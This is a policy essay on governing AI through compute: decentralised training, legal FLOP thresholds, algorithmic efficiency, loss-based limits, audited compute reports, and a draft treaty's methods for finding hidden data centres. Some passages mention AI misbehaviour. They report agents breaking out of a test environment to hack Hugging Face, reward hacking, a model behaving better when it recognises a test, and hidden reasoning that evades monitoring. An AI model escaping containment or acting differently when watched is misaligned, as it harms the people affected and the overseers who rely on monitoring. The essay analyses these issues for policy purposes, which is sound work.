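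The argument about fibre is now weaker, since Google's experiment ran over capacity that data centres can already obtain. The argument about ownership still holds. Low-communication training lets developers use scattered chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips they need, and may well increase it. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant. Some smuggled chips may become more useful, though, because a developer who could buy them only in batches of a few hundred would no longer need to put them all in one building.

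Reinforcement learning could change this assessment. It needs fewer exchanges between chips than the earlier stages of training, so developers can spread it over smaller sites with ordinary connections. If it takes up a growing share of training, more of the total could move out of large clusters. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was highly uncertain because researchers did not yet understand the new approach well. INTELLECT-2's poor results are a reason for doubt, but they come from a single early attempt.

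Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects compute-based controls because he regards AI as ordinary distributed computing, which governments can't control separately. This is a fair description of small models, which run on the same machines as other software, but it fits large-scale training badly. Covenant-72B needed servers full of Nvidia's B200s, and the graphics chips of 280,000 volunteers were equivalent to only a few thousand H100s. As long as specialised chips have such an advantage, governments can restrict them without supervising every computer.

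Supporters of decentralised training see its resistance to control as partly a benefit, because they want collectively owned models as a counterweight to a few powerful companies. Kryś and colleagues add that hospitals, firms or individuals might contribute data they would never hand to an AI developer, because the data could stay on their own machines. They suggest judging the risk by what decentralised models add to those already available. If the models remain far behind the frontier and society has time to prepare defences, governments may not need to intervene. A government trying to enforce a treaty cap on training would still have to worry about runs it could not detect.

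### Stopping a run that no one owns

A government can order a single company to stop a training run. Kryś and colleagues warn that there might be no way to shut down a fully decentralised run, because its nodes would coordinate directly with one another, check each other's work and reorganise when some of them disappeared. No training system was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025, though Prime Intellect had made this a goal. Most still depended on a central server to combine the updates or on an organisation to assign the work.

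Covenant-72B had several such points of control. A program called a validator scored participants' contributions and chose which to use in each round. Participants passed their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. A court order against Cloudflare or the validator's operator could have interrupted the run, but might not have ended it, because participants could have looked for other storage. Covenant AI, the company leading the project, also published intermediate versions of the model, which somebody else could have continued training.

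In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor and accused one of its co-founders of controlling a system that only claimed to be decentralised. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, reports that participants restarted Covenant AI's three networks from public code. The networks could therefore outlast the company that built them, but nobody was trying to keep them closed, and participants risked no penalty for restarting them. If Dare's accusation was right, a government could also have ordered the co-founder to act.

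Participants' hardware and income may be easier to target than the software. A cloud provider can disconnect a customer who rents eight B200s, and a government can restrict the exchanges where participants sell their rewards. Losing a large share of participants would slow a training run even if it didn't stop it. Covenant-72B's developers had to extend their training schedule when fewer participants than expected took part. Pressure on cloud providers would achieve less if training moved to privately owned computers, which Cruz hopes to include in later versions of Orion.

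Once training is finished, there may be nothing left to shut down, because the developer can release the model for anyone to download, as Covenant AI did. Running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres where a government can intervene, but developers are working on ways to spread that task over the internet too. A regulator would have known whom to contact about Covenant AI's model because the company put its name to it, but if an anonymous group published a model, there might be no company to fine.

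## Frontier models trained below the legal compute thresholds

California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute to define a frontier model. Splitting a training run between sites doesn't reduce the total FLOP, so a law that counts the total still applies, but it stops applying if a developer can train the model with less compute than the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

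### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework and report risks from internal use |
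| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports within 72 hours |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results, size and number of users.

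The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to make it easier to apply, according to Netlaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. The changes include a new timetable for high-risk AI systems and a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The 10^25 threshold still applies.

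California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold have to provide only a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

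New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, and all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 10^26 figure predates these laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced the one it set.

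### What Anthropic's disclosure means for each law

Anthropic's figure covers all of a model's training, including the stages after pretraining (the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, confirmed this. SB 53 and the AI Act also count the later stages, so an accounting difference does not explain why Anthropic's models were below the threshold. Many used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

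SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. Training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded that threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, suggests in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. Anthropic would therefore still need a safety framework and an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers.

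SB 53, however, requires transparency reports for individual frontier models. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without a report, even if it were more capable than a model above the law's compute threshold. Anthropic might publish a report anyway, but California could not fine it for not doing so.

The law has a larger gap for a company that never crosses the threshold. Such a company isn't a frontier developer, no matter how capable its models are or how high its revenue is, so even the law's company-level duties don't apply to it. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He expects this to be possible even for a developer that doesn't limit the pace of its own research.

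New York has the same problem, since its threshold is also 10^26. The EU is in a better position because its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the Commission can designate models below it. Anthropic has not said how many of its models are under 10^25.

Regulators would have struggled to discover this themselves. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the compute of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate to 25,000. A government relying on outside estimates could easily misjudge whether such a model crossed the threshold.

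### Why good models need less training compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers obtain from a given amount of compute. It rises when they find better model designs, training methods or data. Measuring it over several years is difficult because AI models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put many benchmarks on one scale:

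score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one far above it scores close to 100%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ratings of two models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. By comparing equally capable models from different years, they estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. An earlier study led by Ho in 2024 found that it halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold fall each year.

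Other estimates are much higher. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. A critic replied that the result depends on starting points such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. According to the critic, this makes later models look like a huge advance, so progress from those starting points should be measured separately from progress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

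This objection matters less for a compute threshold than for the study of algorithms. A regulator wants to know how soon someone can build a model of a certain capability below the limit, and doesn't much care whether the first developer to reach that capability wasted compute. But the high estimate shouldn't be used to predict how quickly the best developers will reduce the compute used in their own training runs.

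A newer model can also be less efficient than an older one. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two openly available model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of their compute, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written mostly by an AI model. The developers of the later models may have had worse data.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

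Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, has made models much more capable without a better pretrained model to start from. The table gives each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so their figures can't be compared with each other. The capability scores come from the original study by Ho and colleagues and from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method.

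| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Score from Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The timing of progress across the industry fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

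Part of o3's advantage comes from the compute it uses when answering. Models like o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Ho and colleagues scored both at their "high" reasoning settings. A longer chain takes more compute and often gives a better answer, but it doesn't add to the model's training compute.

This compute, usually called inference compute, can soon exceed the amount used in training. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Nesov guesses that Opus 4 uses about 450 billion parameters at a time, which would mean 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token:

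10^26 ÷ (9 × 10^11) ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 tokens

After generating 110 trillion tokens for its users, such a model would have used as much compute as a training run at California's threshold. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but neither law's threshold counts compute used to serve users.

Companies are also getting more work out of the compute they use for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

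### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, by training a model on a more capable model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1, to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming without reinforcement learning of their own. Training the model underlying R1 had taken only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

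OpenAI said that month that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from Claude. Moonshot has since released its Kimi K3 models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these models owe to distillation and how much to Moonshot's own methods or the chips it rents.

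The developer of a distilled model doesn't have to repeat the older model's training, so the new model can fall below a compute threshold. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which was later amended. That version covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

These causes overlap, so their effects shouldn't be multiplied. The sixfold estimate comes from the scores of finished models, which already reflect some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation.

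### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a tenfold fall takes:

months = 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(r)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months. At threefold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 25 months. Suppose a legislature wants to cover a dangerous capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, and sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP to leave a tenfold margin. At the faster rate, developers could reach that capability with 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months, and with less than the threshold soon afterwards.

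California's compute threshold has become less effective since Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it has fallen about eightfold since then. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At the same rate, matching it in December 2026 would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold.

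Anthropic's disclosure weakens any expectation legislators had that growth in training compute would keep the best models above 10^26 operations. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, but Anthropic evidently advanced the frontier without always using more. Developers can use better methods either to train a stronger model with the same compute or to train an equally good one with less.

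### Whether to lower the threshold

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets only 15 months of it. Without regular revision, legislators would face the same problem again in early 2028.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden small companies and independent developers, while wealthier competitors could easily afford to comply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. That comparison looks out of date for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that amount.

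If California lowered its threshold but kept the revenue test, the burden on a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be a brief transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety framework. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the final run alone would cost about $21 million at the November 2026 price of rented B300 chips. Independent developers rarely spend that much, though many start-ups could.

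The number of models is a more serious difficulty. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. An office that could closely examine 15 models a year would soon fall behind at the lower threshold, although it could still keep a register of the models. The forecast assumes that training budgets keep growing, so it may be too high if other developers also learn to train good models with less compute.

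Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would cover a steadier number of new models than a fixed one. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year. But a single very large run could raise the threshold above an efficient rival's models, which might be just as capable. Grok 4 would have set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and some of Anthropic's models may be below that.

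California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions in SB 53, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the law, the department must aim for a definition that covers developers who are themselves at the frontier, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

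Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports updating the definition of a frontier model while keeping the law's scope limited. A threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with the existing revenue test, would do both reasonably well. It would again cover companies like Anthropic, even if they stopped training larger models, without imposing the main duties on small developers.

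### Pretraining loss as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models by their pretraining loss instead of their compute. During a test, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text it hasn't seen. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln(p_t)

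T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_t is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position t. Perplexity, a closely related measure, is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects many abilities at once and gives an early warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also accounts for better algorithms, which a FLOP count does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR employee who considers it much better for this purpose than compute alone.

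Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, used OpenAI's own figures to examine the losses of 13 of its models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. An early warning would help because a regulator counting only FLOP could have missed this change.

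Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and forecasting, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's scale, a rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Ho and colleagues also score o3 above GPT-4.5, so this example doesn't depend on Anthropic's own index.

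Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than it is at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look weak is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the model's abilities. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but it would need access to each model before the later stages of training.

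Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to combine smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. He fears this would be less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue reward in ways its developers never intended. Anthropic scored four models with similar later training for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to their developers' intentions. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better.

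This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Models with lower loss can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so they are harder to monitor. This problem worries OpenAI in particular and is a reason to limit pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

### Evaluations and spending tests

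A law could apply stricter duties to any model that exceeds either the compute threshold or a set score on capability tests. This would cover efficiently trained or distilled models that the compute threshold misses. EU law already allows a form of this, because the Commission can designate models partly on their benchmark results.

Choosing the score would be difficult. Ho and colleagues' method reduces a model's abilities to one number, but developers emphasise different skills. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model that is mediocre overall but exceptionally good at designing pathogens could fall below a general threshold, so a law would also need tests for specific dangers. Officials would have to replace those tests regularly as models mastered them.

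Evaluations also come late, because a model's abilities become clear only during and after training, while a developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before starting it. If regulation began at a model's release, officials would miss the period when only the developer was using it. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

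Regulation could also be triggered by a company's spending, which better algorithms don't reduce as directly. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. A company might train its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP after using many times that much compute to learn how to train it.

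A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), combines a spending threshold with a compute threshold. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The $1 billion includes staff pay as well as compute. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

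SB 27 would limit the share of a company's compute used for frontier research and development. It would also make a developer wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Together, the two tests would exempt small developers, which answers much of Sacks's objection. They would also exempt a company that distilled a powerful model for a few million dollars, so a spending test works better for slowing leading developers than for finding every dangerous model.

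### Audited reports of compute use

Limiting the share of compute used for research requires a reliable account of how a company uses its chips. SB 27 would require monthly reports subject to independent verification, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such reports could work.

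The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used, who started the job and what kind of work it was. It would convert the hours for different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers would then decide which jobs helped make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

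In one of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data. Safety filters and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. A regulator could use such a report to check whether a company that had promised to slow down was moving chips away from capability research.

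Dean and Larsen think the basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but claim that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. Nobody has tested this at a large AI company. If the error were 6% of all compute, a company with the capacity of Colossus 2 could have 90,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough for nearly three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. That error is tolerable in a policy meant to slow research, but too large for a ban on individual training runs.

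Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the reports as part of the safety framework required by SB 53, and later through a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic has begun to publish similar information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, the share of its research that AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

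### Finding the models to evaluate

Evaluators can test only the models they know about and can access. When a company tells a regulator that it is training a model with more than a certain number of FLOP, the regulator learns who has the model and when to ask for access. Evaluations can't replace this information, because without it officials would learn of the model only when the developer released it, an employee reported it or it caused harm.

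A government could therefore use the two measures in sequence, first setting a low compute threshold that triggers only a short notification, then using evaluations to decide which models should face stricter duties. The low threshold would capture many harmless models, but each notification would take little work. Companies would also have less reason to complain about an imprecise threshold if crossing it did not by itself bring heavy obligations.

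*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53's approach as one in which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check their claims. The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the important decisions in applying the law. If an efficient developer falls outside the law's definition of a covered company, officials have no disclosure from it to check.

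Even a covered company may not have to report what officials most want to know. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold concerns the kind of incident, so lowering the compute threshold would not have made this one reportable.

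Compute reports help least with developers who don't cooperate. A company that trains a capable model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 16,000 H100s for 90 days, half as many as at 10^26, and can hide them more easily. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN and one other user concluded that Anthropic's disclosure makes it harder to verify an international limit on AI. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that matching Fable 5 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, a proposed treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave a hundredfold margin, but if that margin shrank sixfold a year, it would last only about two and a half years.

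## A treaty cap on training and the search for hidden data centres

The cap of 10^24 FLOP comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

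No government has adopted the draft, and its authors acknowledge that the political will is missing. It is still the most detailed account of what a strict limit on training would require. Its authors believe a single violation could lead to human extinction.

### The limits and the reasons for them

| Limit | What happens above it | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Training is banned | Slightly below DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), and below the level the authors expect to be dangerous with 2025 methods |
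| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of existing models is banned | Many models above 10^24 are already public, so governments can prevent only large modifications |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | Hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident |
| 16 H100-equivalents, in computing power or memory | The owner must register the chips and keep them at a monitored site | Few individuals own that many, and they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP |

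Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap on training low because they don't know how much training would make a model dangerous, and they expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and achieves 50% utilisation:

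16 × 2 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating but would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think the limit might eventually have to fall to eight H100s.

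The United States and China would oversee the treaty through an executive council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that body the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would allow only training methods from an agreed list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

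Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The technical body would approve every transfer and certify the destruction of broken chips. It would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

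Companies could keep running existing models at the monitored sites. Inspectors could check that nobody was training new ones by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning samples of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which allow a model to answer users but hamper conventional training. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

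### How small a violation can be

A cluster at the registration limit is just two servers. With overheads, it draws about 22 kilowatts, roughly what a public charging post can supply to one electric car.

The table combines Scher and colleagues' timetable for finding clusters with their estimates of how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the cap. The power figures assume 1.4 kW per chip.

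| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding them | Use of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Limited |
| 100 | 140 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Except for the largest clusters, inspectors would find clusters of each size shortly before they could finish a forbidden run begun on the treaty's first day. If the search for 100-chip clusters ran three weeks late, an owner could complete a run before inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how easily authorities could find 1,000 chips, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

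A 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or only about 130 on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Even the larger cluster draws 0.45 MW, so satellites and electricity records can do little to help enforce the cap itself.

Intelligence agencies can do more against the violations that matter most. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, training it in 90 days requires about 32,000 H100s and 45 MW, which is well within the range that agencies can probably detect. The cap is below the dangerous level, so inspectors have a margin for error, and for now a hidden 320-chip cluster would break the treaty without necessarily defeating its purpose.

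### What open-source monitoring has found

Satellite images have already revealed much about China's AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's analysts combined satellite images with company statements, the likely supply of Huawei's chips and a model that estimates power use from cooling equipment. They judged that one building was operating, in part because coloured streaks in an August 2026 image showed that its cooling fans were turning. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could reach the treaty's cap in about nine hours.

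Images of a second site in the region do not show who owns or uses its chips, or whether they are used for training. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the site at 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW, but names ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips. The evidence of training comes from the site's operator, VNET, which has said that it handles training-related requests.

Both sites appear to use more power than Nvidia hardware would. The estimates imply that their computing equipment uses 1.8 to 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kW for an actual H100. A secret cluster of these Huawei chips would therefore be somewhat easier to find than an Nvidia cluster with the same computing capacity.

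Public monitoring misses many smaller sites. Epoch AI told users of its map that data centres below 100 MW could together provide significant AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A site just under that size could hold about 70,000 H100s, more than twice the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. These sites are missing mainly because a small research group has limited time. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking future agreements.

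Watching only the best-known developers would not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total was between 12 million and 16 million H100-equivalents, so others used at least 6 million. Most of these were probably doing ordinary work, such as recommending videos or running openly available models. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

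By the same estimates, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so 4 million to 8 million were still in transit, in storage or being installed. A treaty inspector who compared sales records with working data centres would find a gap of that size even if nobody was cheating.

### Chip accounting, money and witnesses

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from the same institute, Rahman (2026) judged that developers could exceed such caps by spreading training over many small clusters, though at rising cost. The institute had already revised the draft to address this problem. The original limit counted only computing power, but the revised one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*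 (2026) estimates that the added memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

More sites help inspectors only if somebody notices them, and chip accounting is the most direct way to find them. Governments would require owners to report their clusters, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They could also pay owners to hand over chips, or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites.

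The count of chips would have to be almost complete. If 20 million H100-equivalents exist, the 320 needed for a training run at the cap are one in every 62,500. The hundreds of thousands of chips probably smuggled into China would be the hardest to count. Tracking new chips from the factory should work much better, and the old ones will wear out or become obsolete.

Auditors can look for the money as well as the chips. A company would struggle to hide $800 million of H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, from its accountants, lenders and suppliers. A cluster of 320 H100s costs $8 million, which is still noticeable in a small company's books, but a government could easily hide it in a military budget. Financial intelligence therefore works much better against private violators than against state projects.

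To find hidden state projects, the draft relies heavily on people who know about them. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and void any contract that forbids them to speak. One precedent is an American law that allowed up to a hundred Soviet-era defectors a year, with their families, to settle permanently in the United States.

The chance that an insider reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with three times the compute allowed by the proposed cap, has 199 listed authors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation during a year, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99^199, or about 86%. For a team of 20, it is 18%. The 1% is invented, and a state would choose people less likely to talk than average. If AI could do more of the engineering,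 fewer people would need to know.

A whistleblower's report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and the inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site while they waited. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, too few for random searches of small buildings but enough to follow up good leads.

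The rule for approving inspections is a serious weakness. Each inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese project, the treaty would give it no way to inspect it without China's consent. A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and each country would keep using its satellites and spies.

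### Combining layers of verification

Every method can miss something, so verification has to combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four parts. Inspectors must check that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centres.

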